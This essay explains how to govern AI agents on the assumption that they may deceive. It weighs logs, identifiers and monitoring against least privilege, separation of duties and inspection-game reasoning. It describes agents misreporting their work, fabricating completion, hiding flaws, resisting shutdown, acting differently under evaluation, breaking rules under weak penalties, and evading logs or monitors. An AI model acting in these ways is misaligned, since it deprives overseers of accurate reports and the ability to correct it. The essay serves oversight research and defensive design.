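# Governing AI agents on the assumption that they may deceive: independent records, outside limits and separate environments

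## AI agents, the people they act for, and the records of what they do

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent carries out a task over many steps with little or no human input between them. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the example of an agent filing expenses from a business trip. The agent reads a photograph of each receipt, picks out the amount and the vendor, and submits the expense through the company's system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent may ask whether it should look up the expense policy before it tries again. The paper describes this pattern as a loop in which the model plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts, until it finishes the task or needs to ask a person something.

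An OECD expert group reserves the term "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that divide a complex task among themselves, according to the OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*. Most other writers use "AI agent" and "agentic AI" loosely, and many single agents can in any case start subagents and give them part of the work.

Organisations increasingly let agents change code, update customer accounts or approve payments on live systems. The people responsible seldom watch each step. They learn what an agent did from records, some of which the agent writes itself.

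### Principals, deployers and developers

In law, an agent is someone who acts for another person, the principal. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies this relationship to AI: a user delegates authority, and the system acts on the user's behalf. It also notes that AI adds a third party, the developer, who determines what the agent can do at all.

The principal of an AI agent is the person or organisation it acts for. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent to work and decides what it can access. Often one company is both. But if an accounting firm runs an agent to prepare a client's tax return, the client is the principal, the firm is the deployer, and the company that trained the model is the developer.

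### Tool calls and credentials

A language model produces only text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details. A call to an email tool, for example, might include an address and a message. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes this exchange in five steps. The application, which is the software around the model, sends the model a prompt and a list of available tools; the model responds with a tool call; the application runs the corresponding code; the application sends the output back; and the model gives a final answer or makes another call.

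Anthropic's *How tool use works* stresses that the model never runs anything on its own. Every action passes through other software, which can store each request and result whether or not the model reports them. That software usually belongs to the deployer. For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the operation on its own servers and sends the deployer a list of what ran and what came back.

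A tool normally needs a credential, such as a password, key or token, to access another system. Deployers therefore control what an agent can access largely through the credentials they give it. Under least privilege, a long-standing security rule, an agent or person gets only the access the task needs.

*Back to the Future*, by two identity specialists at the US standards institute NIST, describes common shortcuts in giving agents access. People give agents their own passwords. Developers give them long-lived keys that open everything a service offers but don't prove who is holding them. Many agents also run on an employee's computer under the employee's own account, so the systems they use may record their actions as the employee's.

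### Development, staging and production

Software teams normally build software and try it out in a development environment, which is separate from the production environment, the live systems and data that users depend on. The British government's guide for its own digital teams, *Working in pre-production environments* (2016), describes how code usually moves from one to the other. Developers experiment in their own environments, combine their code in an integration environment, and then test it in staging, which is the last environment before production and copies it as closely as possible.

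A mistake in staging should therefore not affect users, but this holds only if staging credentials do not also give access to production. In the US state of Georgia, the Georgia Technology Authority's *Separate Production and Development Environments* requires different passwords for the two. It also either bars developers from production or limits them to troubleshooting there, with a record of everything they do.

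### Who writes the record

The self-report is the agent's own account of what it did, given in a summary, a status message or an answer to a question. It is the record that people actually read. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) observe in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers now hand over a task and come back to a report, which often becomes the main account of what changed. Agents that resume the work in a later session may also depend on the report, so a false statement can pass from one agent to the next.

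The activity log is the record of the agent's tool calls and their results, kept by the software that runs the agent. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) counts it as an advantage over human agents, since a developer can build an AI agent to record its activities automatically and in detail. But the log contains only what the agent requested and what came back, and work by subagents may be in a different file. For *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) had to collect the subagents' records, which each product stored in its own way, before they could check which files various agents had opened.

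The system that receives an agent's action, such as a database, a bank or a network gateway, usually keeps its own record. That record can expose actions missing from the agent's activity log. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose log lists three emails while the mail gateway shows four. An auditor with only the log could not detect the omission, because the log would look the same if the agent had sent only three. Checking each record against the other tests whether the logged actions took place and whether the log is complete.

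The same paper treats the agent and the team that runs it as a single audited party. This complicates any simple ranking of records, because an activity log may be independent of the model and still be under the full control of a deployer with something to hide. If the agent writes the log itself as it works, the log is a self-report. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls an audit that rests on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence".

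Many models also produce a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, in which they work through the task before acting. Agents don't always write this text for a reader. OpenAI requires developers to pass the reasoning back to the model with each tool result, so that the model can use it in its next step. A trace can contain plans and doubts that the agent leaves out of its self-report. It can also mislead, because models' written reasoning may omit what really drove an answer, according to earlier research cited by Smyth and colleagues.

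### An invented example: a table deleted in staging

Suppose an online shop's developers ask an agent to fix the staging site's order page, which stopped loading after an update. The agent finds two database tables, "orders" and "orders_old", and concludes that "orders_old" is a leftover that is blocking the update. It means to delete "orders_old", but its command deletes "orders". It then reruns the update, which creates a new, empty "orders" table, and the page loads. The agent reports that it removed a leftover table and reran the update, and that the order page works again.

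| Record | Who writes it | What it contains | Could the agent have shaped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The agent | The page works; the agent removed a leftover table and reran the update | Yes, every word |
| Reasoning trace | The agent, as it works | A decision to delete "orders_old" and no sign of a second thought | Yes, though the agent did not write it as a report |
| Activity log | The software that runs the agent | A command to delete "orders", a reply that the command succeeded, the rerun, the page loading | It chose the commands; it could change the entries only with write access to the place where the software stores them |
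| Receiving-system record | The staging database | The deletion of "orders", the time, and the account that ordered it | Only if its credential also gave it control over the database's own logging |

A developer who reads only the agent's self-report has no reason to look further. The activity log records the deletion, but as one line among many, followed by a success message because the command worked as written. The database also records the deletion, under the agent's account or, if the agent used a developer's password, under that developer's name.

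The last column depends far more on access than on the type of record. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, includes a scenario in which a deployer gives a patch-installing agent broad permission to write files. A malicious insider asks the agent to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, deleting receiving-system records without any intent to deceive.

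### Error, fabrication and concealment

In the staging example, the agent made an error, and its trace suggests that it believed what it reported. Yang and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which an agent added code to create some missing database tables and told the user that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same failures, because the agent's routine discarded every command it should have run.

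Sometimes even the activity log matches an agent's mistaken report. In a test from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a product return on a shopping site and received a forged message that the return had gone through. It declared the task finished without checking the order's status. The same agent completed the task when the researchers did not interfere with the connection. A log of the forged run would match the agent's report, and only the shop's records would show that no return had arrived.

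Fabrication is claiming to have done something that was not done. The staging agent would have fabricated if it had added that it made a backup first when the log contained no backup command. An investigator can establish fabrication without knowing the agent's motive. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming as asserting, in the agent's final response, an action or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. An agent that claims to have read a file it never opened meets this definition, whatever led to the claim. They distinguish overclaiming from hallucination, which researchers judge against the input or general knowledge, whereas an overclaim conflicts with a record of the agent's own actions that the agent already has.

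Strategic concealment means hiding something to reach a goal. The staging agent would be doing this if it noticed the empty table and left it out of the report because the developers might otherwise withdraw its access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners state that some AI systems have demonstrated a capacity for strategic deception. Their examples are an agent that misrepresents its actions to avoid being shut down and one that keeps quiet about security flaws it has found.

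Concealment is much harder to establish than fabrication, because it requires evidence of what the agent had noticed and what it was trying to do. A faithful reasoning trace might contain that evidence, but a database does not. A similar difficulty arose in *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of embodied agents (ones that move around and handle objects in an environment), where some models reported success after making no progress. The models may have misjudged the situation or used the success report as a default way to end the task, and the researchers could not tell which from behaviour alone.

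### The adversarial assumption

A deployer thus has to choose safeguards without knowing which kind of false report to expect. Under the adversarial assumption, those safeguards must hold even if the agent tries to defeat them, whether or not anyone expects it to try. This is similar to separation of duties, the principle that no single party can both carry out a consequential action and approve or record it. A company applies that principle when it requires two signatures on large payments, and doing so does not accuse its bookkeeper of theft.

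Under the rule, the online shop would give the agent its own account, store the database's log where that account cannot write, and have someone compare the agent's report with the log before closing the job. These measures would catch the deletion equally well whether it was accidental or deliberate.

Official advice supports most of this approach. The six agencies tell organisations to assume that agents "may behave unexpectedly", a weaker premise than hostility, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Several of their recommendations would also help against a hostile agent. They want deployers to deny agents write access to logs, to require human approval for any request to delete a log, and to test regularly whether agents can get past their safeguards.

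Such precautions take time and money and make agents less useful, and people who work on agent governance disagree about how many are worthwhile. Advocates of visibility want identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and activity logs, so that deployers and regulators can see what agents are doing and respond. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) set out this position early. Those who plan for hostile agents want the limits on an agent, and the records of its actions, kept where the agent cannot reach them. Others regard most failures as ordinary mistakes, by agents and by the people who gave them too much access, and focus on ensuring that an identifiable person or company is accountable for the result.

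## The case for governing agents through visibility

In this debate, visibility means information about who uses AI agents, where, how and for what purpose. *Visibility into AI Agents* bases its case on how people already supervise those who act for them. Employers review their employees' work, shareholders rely on audits and company reports, and citizens can request government records. These arrangements exist because someone who hands over a task usually knows less about how it is going than the person doing it, and they don't presume dishonesty.

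The paper focuses on agents already in use. Developers can test a model before release, but they cannot foresee every tool that users will connect to it. Two agents built on the same model may also have different tools and instructions.

### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's output that shows the recipient that an agent is involved. It could be a line in the header of a request to another company's software, or a watermark on an image. Some identifiers would show only that an agent was involved. Others would point to a particular agent and lead to an "agent card", which describes the underlying model, the agent's tools and permissions, and the people and companies behind it. The paper gives the example of a regulator who receives reports of an agent running financial scams. If the transactions carry an identifier, the regulator can look up the card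 and ask the deployer to investigate the agent or shut it down.

Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks whatever breaks a rule. Agents act so quickly that software has to do most of the monitoring. Monitoring works best for clear-cut limits, such as a ban on certain tools or on sending out sensitive data. A monitor can also watch many agents at once, which helps when behavior that may be harmless in one agent, such as moving money rapidly, could contribute to a market crash if a vast number did it. When the monitor flags an action, the deployer can pause the agent until the user confirms it, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. The deployer can do all this without storing the data, which matters to business customers with secrets to protect.

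Activity logs require storage. The paper proposes that both the deployer and the providers of the agent's tools and services keep them. The deployer's log is better for understanding how a tool affected the agent's overall behaviour, and the provider's for understanding the effects of the tool itself. The level of detail should rise with the risk, from summaries or samples to a full record of everything an agent does in a high-risk setting.

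Some logs would have to outlast the agent. The paper describes an agent that screens job applicants, interviews them, makes the hiring decisions and then analyses how the new employees perform. Any bias could take years to notice, and the worst effects might be visible only to someone comparing many companies that use such agents.

### From records to shared systems

A log in one company's files is of limited use to anyone outside the company. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) therefore proposed shared systems that would let outsiders identify an agent, interact with it and respond when it causes harm. They compare training an agent to behave well to teaching people to drive, and their own proposals to the traffic lights, emergency lanes and speed cameras that road safety also needs.

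Identity binding would link an agent to a person or company that can be held responsible for it, as a number plate links a car to its owner. The link need not be public, since a trusted intermediary could hold the information and release it only when someone has a legitimate claim. An agent ID would distinguish each running agent from others based on the same model, and could connect subagents to the agent that created them. People who deal with an agent could file incident reports about it, which would help with agents that users run on their own computers, where no deployer monitors them.

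Other proposals go beyond keeping records. An oversight layer would detect when a person needs to step in and let them reject the agent's action. A rollback would undo an action already taken. Both still rely on records. For example, reversing a payment requires knowing which payment the agent made.

The idea has since reached the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by ITU, combines elements of both papers. It describes a persistent identifier and an agent card on every action, along with monitors and permission systems that can pause or reverse risky behaviour. It also describes tamper-evident logs, which reveal any later change and which regulators or courts can inspect after an incident. In July 2026 ITU announced a focus group on the identity and trustworthiness of agents. Its work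 includes keeping meaningful human control over tasks such as making financial transactions and operating critical infrastructure.

Researchers, AI companies and government institutes that met in Singapore in May 2026 made auditability one of ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did, both during a task and afterwards. The principle calls on companies that build agents to provide logs of inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs and outcomes. The logs should also cover the agent's reasoning, including how it broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced its decisions. This record of reasoning would come from reasoning traces, which can mislead, so it deserves less confidence than the rest. The principle also calls for an interface where users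 can inspect what the agent did for them.

Deployers are responsible for adapting the logging to the setting in which the agent works, protecting the logs against tampering, and setting up monitoring and alerts so that the data is useful when something goes wrong. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep the logs coherent from one agent to the next.

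### Why records come first

Suppose an agent at an accounting firm emails a client's tax return to a stranger. The client first has to find out that an agent sent it, and whose agent it was. The next dispute is over who was responsible. An employee may have typed the wrong address, the firm may have given the agent a contact list it didn't need, or the model may have chosen the wrong recipient unprompted. With a detailed log, investigators can trace the agent's behaviour to particular choices by the people around it, which gives a court or an insurer a basis for deciding who should pay.

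The log can also help prevent a repetition, because it shows the developer which step went wrong. If forty firms report the same error, the fault probably lies in something they share, such as the model, which no single firm could find out from its own records. *Visibility into AI Agents* emphasises such patterns because agents that share components may also share weaknesses. Some problems arise only between agents. In price collusion, for example, each agent's behaviour may look unremarkable until someone notices that their prices move together.

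Supporters of visibility also make the stronger claim that stricter regimes cannot work without records. A rule that a person must approve large payments has little force if nobody can check whether the approval came before the payment. To reduce an agent's access to the minimum, a deployer has to know what access the agent uses. *Governing AI Agents* argues that developers and regulators should prioritize visibility because it helps people evaluate whether any strategy for governing agents is effective.

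Taken literally, the claim goes too far. A deployer that cuts an agent off from the internet stops it from sending emails even if nobody keeps a log. But without a record, the deployer would not know how often the agent had tried, or whether it had found another route. So even someone who puts containment first has good reason to want records.

Logging is also less burdensome than most other safeguards. Deployers can already see the inputs and outputs of the agents they run, and common software for building agents already logs some actions. Logging lets an agent keep working, whereas an approval step halts it until a person responds. OpenAI has suggested giving users a ledger of an agent's actions so that they can check the work without approving each step. The burden grows with the risk, because riskier uses call for very detailed logs, which take expertise to analyse and may contain a lot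 of private information.

Records also put pressure on people. Chan and colleagues point out that an oversight layer could record a user's explicit approval of an action that later harmed someone, which would make responsibility easier to assess. A manager who knows that approvals are recorded has a reason to read a request before approving it. Banks and other service providers could add to the pressure by refusing agents without identifiers, and governments could consider a deployer's record-keeping when they determine liability. These incentives would work even if the agent had no intentions, since the people in charge have money and reputations to lose.

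### Who holds the log

Logs can help people govern a deceptive agent, even one capable of falsifying its own records, because someone else can keep them. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, deployers and service providers hold the logs and can record an agent's requests regardless of what the agent later reports. Training models to confess their own misconduct might add useful information, but the case for visibility does not depend on it.

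This reply works best when a deployer runs the agent as a service. Users can also download a model and run an agent on their own hardware, and someone planning a crime has a strong reason to do so. *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests two ways to extend oversight to these agents. Companies that rent out computing power could ask their large customers to prove they have visibility measures in place, and service providers could deal only with agents that carry an identifier.

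The paper acknowledges drawbacks to both options. A few companies dominate cloud computing, so monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. An agent can also avoid a service's official interface for software by using the website as a person would. To limit the intrusion, the paper proposes requiring identifiers only for high-risk services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens, and giving investigators only the records they need. It does not call for immediate adoption and recommends more research on the harms the measures themselves might do.

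### Completeness, attention and time

A log that the agent cannot alter must also be complete. Deployers choose which inputs and outputs to record, and some AI providers promise business customers that they will keep no logs. Subagents create further gaps. In 2024, *Visibility into AI Agents* warned that no method existed for determining when an agent had created a subagent, and Smyth and colleagues' difficulties in gathering subagents' records suggest that the problem remains.

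Someone also has to read the record. Chan and colleagues expect people to ignore warnings that are too frequent or too complicated, just as they skip the terms of service on websites. They also expect people to trust automated systems without checking them. An AI monitor could read the record instead, but a highly capable one is expensive to run, and a cheaper one may miss more.

An agent can also take several consequential steps before anyone notices, and a real-time monitor catches only what it can immediately recognise as a problem. Reading a log the next morning is enough if the agent's mistake can be reversed, as many wrong database entries can, but not if the agent has made someone's medical records public. Rollbacks would make more mistakes reversible, though Chan and colleagues warn that an easy way to undo actions could make developers and users less careful.

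Even *Visibility into AI Agents* concludes that visibility is "not by itself sufficient", because people harmed by an agent may understand exactly what happened and still lack the power to do anything about it.

### How far practice lags

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compiles what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by the end of 2025. The agents included chat assistants with tools, agents that operate a web browser, and platforms on which businesses build their own agents. Ten of the 30 provided detailed traces of their actions along with visible reasoning. Another six showed a summary of the reasoning without detailed records of tool calls. Twelve of the 30 offered no monitoring of usage, or only a notice when the user reached a limit.

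Identification was even rarer. Only seven agents published stable details that websites could use to recognise them, and only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its web requests so that websites could verify their source. Six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers on home or local connections. For 21 agents, the researchers found no documentation that the agent disclosed by default that it was AI.

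Developers have a commercial reason not to identify their agents, because websites can more easily block agents that are identified. Amazon threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity because Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for a user works just like a human assistant. If that view prevails, identifiers will probably spread only where a law or a powerful service provider requires them.

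The index measures public documentation, and its researchers did not test how the agents behaved. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries, but developers may have safeguards they have not disclosed. For many of the business platforms, the researchers could not tell whether customers can monitor individual runs. They gave developers four weeks to correct the entries, and the developers of only four agents gave substantive comments.

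Evidence on the companies that use agents comes mostly from surveys. According to *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a press release from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 68% of organisations cannot clearly distinguish agents' activity from people's. The full results, in Baron's *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (2026), show that the 68% are respondents who could not tell the two apart "very clearly", so they may include some who can do it reasonably well. In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to the context or person that prompted them, although only 25% agreed strongly.

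The survey collected 228 online responses from IT and security professionals in January 2026. Aembit, a company that sells identity and access management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questionnaire. The percentages are therefore a rough guide at best, but the answers about accounts suggest why attribution is difficult. Among respondents, 43% said their agents act through shared or generic accounts, and 31% said they act through a human user's account. Only 36% said they give agents their own identities. Respondents could choose more than one answer, so a single company may do all three.

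Many of these professionals want the measures that the visibility position recommends. When asked which capabilities would most help them expand their use of agents safely, 52% chose real-time visibility into agents' actions and 45% chose a clear separation between the identities of agents and humans. Only 24% chose an immediate way to shut an agent off or revoke its access.

Two other surveys by the same association point to more basic gaps. In one, commissioned by the identity company Strata, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) found that 84% of organisations doubted they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access controls. In the other, it found that 82% of enterprises had agents in their systems that they had not known about, and companies cannot review an agent's logs until they have found the agent.

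## The case for planning as if the agent may be hostile

People plan for a hostile agent because nobody can yet verify what an agent will try to do. Good test results are weak evidence because some agents may behave differently during an evaluation, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies warn. An agent's reasoning trace may leave out what drove a decision. An agent that has worked well for months may still read a malicious instruction hidden in an email. The position therefore rests on the adversarial assumption that safeguards should hold whatever the agent intends.

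A deployer who accepts this asks what the agent could do with its access and what would stop it. An instruction to ask before deleting anything works only if the agent follows it. A database account without permission to delete tables would stop the agent from deleting them even if it ignored its instructions or an attacker had taken it over.

### What reading the logs cannot do

Deployers who rely on reading an agent's log assume that the log is accurate, that they will have time to act on it, that the agent behaves the same when nobody is looking, and that the risk of being caught affects what it does. A hostile agent could make any of these assumptions false.

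An agent with write access to its log can change it, and one without that access may still influence what the log contains, because it chooses which tools to use and some tools work outside the area the deployer monitors. Accurate log entries can also be misleading. The six agencies describe an organisation that lets an agent approve purchases and gives it broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Because a trusted account carried out every action, the log looks legitimate and the organisation takes longer to notice. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), a survey of mathematical models of inspection, treats verification as a game because the party under inspection can manipulate the data to hide illegal actions.

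Even an accurate log may reveal harm too late to undo it. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) includes a similar case, a series of thefts of nuclear material in which the thief keeps whatever he has already taken, even if an inspector catches him later.

Von Stengel's model also covers an inspectee who behaves well only under observation. The inspector has fewer inspections than days, and the inspectee can count the visits. With two days, one inspection and a penalty nine times the gain from a violation, the inspector's best strategy is to visit on the first day with a probability of only one in eleven, because an inspectee who sees that visit can break the rule freely on the second day. An agent that could tell when a monitor was running would have a similar advantage.

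Discovery also deters only those who have something to lose. The amount of inspection a deployer needs depends heavily on how much that is.

### The inspection game

Researchers have used inspection games to study arms control, tax audits and fare evasion. In the simplest version, an agent gains g from a violation that escapes inspection and loses L if an inspector catches it. Suppose the inspector checks a random share p of the agent's actions and never misses a violation among them. On average, a violation then brings the agent

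(1 − p)g − pL

while good behaviour brings it zero. The violation pays when the expression is positive, which is when p is below g/(g + L).

With g = 1 and L = 9, the threshold is 10%, so inspecting one action in ten is enough. With L = 0, the threshold rises to 100%. Any action that might escape inspection is then worth trying, so the deployer has to inspect almost everything.

The required share also depends heavily on two assumptions, that inspections catch every violation and that catching the agent takes away its gain. Real inspections miss things, and if each one catches a violation with probability d, the required share rises to g/(d(g + L)). If the review happens after the agent has done something irreversible, the agent keeps g and loses L only if the inspector catches it, so it gains on average from the violation whenever p is below g/L. The table shows the share of actions a deployer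 would have to inspect in each case.

| Loss L, for a gain of 1 | Inspection catches every violation and blocks it | Inspection catches 80% of violations and blocks them | Inspection catches every violation, but after the agent has its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10% | 12.5% | About 11% |
| 1 | 50% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 80% | 100% | No share is enough |
| 0 | 100% | No share is enough | No share is enough |

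Reading every line of the log afterwards does not deter an agent that has nothing to lose, so only a check that stops an action before it takes effect will work against it.

*Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight*, a study of port security, reached a similar result with a more detailed model. The defender will probably have to inspect every container unless it can credibly threaten attackers with severe retaliation, in which case inspecting some of them may be enough.

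Audits can deter companies even at lower detection rates because companies have money to lose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks eight of a company's 20 data-protection controls and finds 80% of the faults in those eight. Any given fault has a 32% chance of being found in one audit and about a 69% chance over three annual audits. At 32%, a penalty slightly more than twice the gain would deter the company. But a faulty control is still there when the auditor returns the next year, whereas an agent can delete a file in a second and leave nothing to inspect except the record.

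### Why an AI agent may have little to lose

Lawyers and economists have long studied how to keep human agents loyal. The main tools are incentives before the work begins, monitoring during it, and enforcement afterwards. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that all three work poorly on AI agents.

Bonuses and fines work on people because people care about money. An AI agent pursues whatever its training and instructions lead it to pursue, which may not include money, freedom or a good reputation. A developer could try to build an agent that valued its own funds, but the agent would then have a conflict of interest with the person it worked for, which is the problem agency law tries to solve. An agent that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist shutdown.

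The same difficulty applies to enforcement. A principal can dismiss a human agent, and a court can fine or imprison one. Kolt finds it unclear how a fine or a prison sentence could deter an AI agent. Shutting the agent down remains possible, but a business that depends on it may suffer most of the harm.

Monitoring has different weaknesses. Agents may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow, and some tasks, such as making business decisions for an online shop, are hard to judge even for someone who sees every step. Kolt cites other legal scholars who call it circular to ask people to check systems designed to outperform them. AI monitors could keep up, but they can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch. Monitoring also identifies problems without penalising or preventing them, so it cannot make up for weak enforcement.

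Training is one kind of penalty that clearly does affect AI models. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained one model to write code and another to audit it, and adjusted the rewards for both as the models learned. With a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced coding hallucinations by 52% compared with their best baselines. They use "incentives" only to mean that training makes a behaviour more likely, and do not assume that the model thinks about rewards.

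Their theory also implies that heavier penalties do not improve the coder's behaviour in equilibrium, because the share of good behaviour depends only on the auditor's own rewards and costs. Heavier penalties instead reduce auditing, since the auditor checks at a rate equal to the coder's gain from misbehaving divided by the size of the penalty, the same ratio as in the table's last column. The equilibrium is unstable, which is why Agarwal and colleagues kept changing the rewards.

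These penalties apply during training. An agent whose model stays fixed after release does not learn from a discovered violation unless someone retrains it or adds the lesson to its instructions. Most deployers cannot retrain the models they rent, so for them L may well be close to zero.

### Limits of the model

An agent whose loss is zero may still follow the rules. The game assumes that the agent has something to gain by breaking them and acts on that calculation, but many agents follow rules even when they see no penalty. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested this with twelve models, each acting as a company's purchasing assistant and choosing a supplier of toner cartridges. A regulation required a supplier with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified one charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. When the instructions stated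 the requirement without mentioning a fine, ten of the twelve models chose a certified supplier every time.

Mentioning a weak penalty made some AI models less compliant. Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100% compliance to 34% when its instructions described an unlikely audit and a $2,400 fine, then returned to 100% with a likely audit and a $7,200 fine. Gemma 4 fell from 100% to 48% under the small fine, while GPT-OSS and Qwen 3.5 stayed at 100%. Okamoto and colleagues ran each condition 25 times, so small differences may be chance, but Gemini's drop is too large for that.

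Gemini's behaviour resembles the calculation in the inspection game, except that the company, not Gemini, would have paid the fine. An agent's choices can apparently depend on its principal's losses even when it has none of its own. Deployers may therefore be able to deter agents by describing penalties, though the description can backfire. When the fine was small and the rule was described neutrally, telling xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast that another company had been fined also raised its compliance from 8% to 92%.

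Deadlines mattered more than the simple model would suggest. Under the same weak enforcement, no model followed the regulations more than 9% of the time when an employee claimed the task was urgent. Adding an instruction to obey the law whatever the user asked restored full compliance in only one model. A busy employee can therefore cause a violation even if the agent is not hostile. The agents usually did not hide what they were doing, either. In 96% of the violations, the agent mentioned the regulation it was breaking in its stated reasoning, and the other 4% may have been oversights.

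Kolt objects more broadly that many failures of AI agents come from incompetence. An agent that misunderstands a refund policy cannot be deterred, because it has not chosen to break a rule. Inspection can still block the mistaken refund, but the threat of inspection will not prevent it.

L might also be well above zero for an agent with a goal it could no longer pursue after shutdown, such as the one in the agencies' example, which misrepresents its actions to avoid shutdown. Such an agent would have a reason to behave but an equally good reason to hide its violations, so a harsher response to discovery could make discovery less likely.

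The inspection game is therefore most useful as a worst case. It shows what a deployer would need if the agent had something to gain and little to lose, but not how often that is true. It also treats every action as equally tempting. In a real company, though, a few actions, such as large payments and deletions, account for most of the possible damage, so it makes sense to check those first.

### Rules from older security practice

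A deployer who cannot raise L can reduce what the agent can gain, check actions before they take effect, and keep the agent away from the evidence. Computer security had rules for each of these long before AI agents existed.

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder described eight design principles for protecting computers in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They explained that no complete method existed for building large systems without flaws, so designers had to rely on rules that experience had shown to be useful. Deployers of AI agents now face a similar problem.

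One of these rules was least privilege, which already applied to programs as well as people. In the inspection game, least privilege reduces g. An agent that can read last month's orders but not customers' card details has less to steal, so a deployer can check it less often.

Complete mediation requires checking authority for every access to every object. An agent that was allowed to read a file on Monday must pass the check again on Tuesday, because its task or permissions may have changed. The six agencies give the example of a support agent that relies on authorisation decisions saved when it started. After an attacker takes over one of its components, the agent can still call sensitive account functions, because nothing checks each new request.

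Complete mediation, which checks every access for authority, is the closest thing in ordinary security to inspecting 100% of actions. It is practical because software does the checking, and the check happens before the action takes effect. But it establishes only whether the agent is allowed to make a payment, not whether the payment is sensible. A hostile agent could do a lot of damage within its permissions, so complete mediation needs to be combined with least privilege. A person also has to judge some requests. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access and that creates an opportunity for human judgment.

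Separation of duties comes from accounting. David Clark and David Wilson brought it into computer security in 1987, in a paper comparing commercial and military security policies. They argued that businesses worry most about fraud and error, and that a sound system divides a transaction among several people. In a purchase, for example, one person authorises the order, another records the delivery, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises the payment. A thief would then need accomplices to make the business pay for goods that never arrived.

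Replacing the second person with a second AI agent gives less protection than it seems to, because two copies of the same model may make the same mistake or follow the same malicious instruction. Agarwal and colleagues also note that an AI system and its auditor may collude. A person, a model from another developer or a simple program with fixed rules would be a more independent check. Separating development environments from production applies a similar idea to whole systems.

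In the field of AI control, researchers design and test safeguards on the assumption that the model itself may be working against its users.

### Limits without accusations

Organisations have long applied these rules to their own employees. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Mitigation for U.S. Critical Infrastructure Entities* (2024) describes a common pattern in which trusted and capable people run into personal difficulties and turn to doing harm. A background check at hiring cannot rule this out. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* therefore recommends least privilege and separation of duties, with strict access controls and monitoring for staff with special privileges.

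These limits apply to everyone, like the two-signature rule for large payments, so being subject to them does not imply suspicion. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes a guide to insider threats that covers negligent and accidental harm as well as malice. The American Public Power Association's summary lists a supportive culture, civil liberties and help for people before they cause harm among the guide's principles. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reported that CISA revised the guide in September 2026, for the first time since 2020. By then, many organisations had growing numbers of AI agents with access to their systems.

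The comparison with employees is imperfect, but the differences are reasons to rely more on limits for agents. Fear of losing a career or reputation, or of going to prison, does much to deter employees, and colleagues may notice when something is wrong. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that security staff already struggle to identify reliable warning signs in people and know even less about what to look for in an AI system.

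Monitoring and limits are also easier to justify for agents than for employees. Recording an employee's every keystroke is intrusive and bad for morale, and refusing someone access can look like an insult. Deployers have less reason to worry about offending an agent, but they still have to consider the privacy of the people whose data it handles and the delays caused by making it wait.

### The advice of six cybersecurity agencies

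*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the agencies published in May 2026, includes a short passage on deceptive behaviour. It gives the examples of avoiding shutdown and hiding security flaws. The agencies also suggest that misleading behaviour could arise because designers optimise agents to perform well on important tests, so agents may learn to adapt and produce good results whenever an evaluation seems to be under way. An agent could do this without planning to deceive anyone. The passage doesn't estimate how common such behaviour is.

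The agencies' general advice is to plan for unexpected behaviour, whether it results from error, attack or deception. An organisation can therefore justify strong safeguards without first settling whether AI models can have intentions. For now, the agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk tasks that do not involve sensitive information. Organisations should begin with little access and autonomy and expand them only as the evidence supports it.

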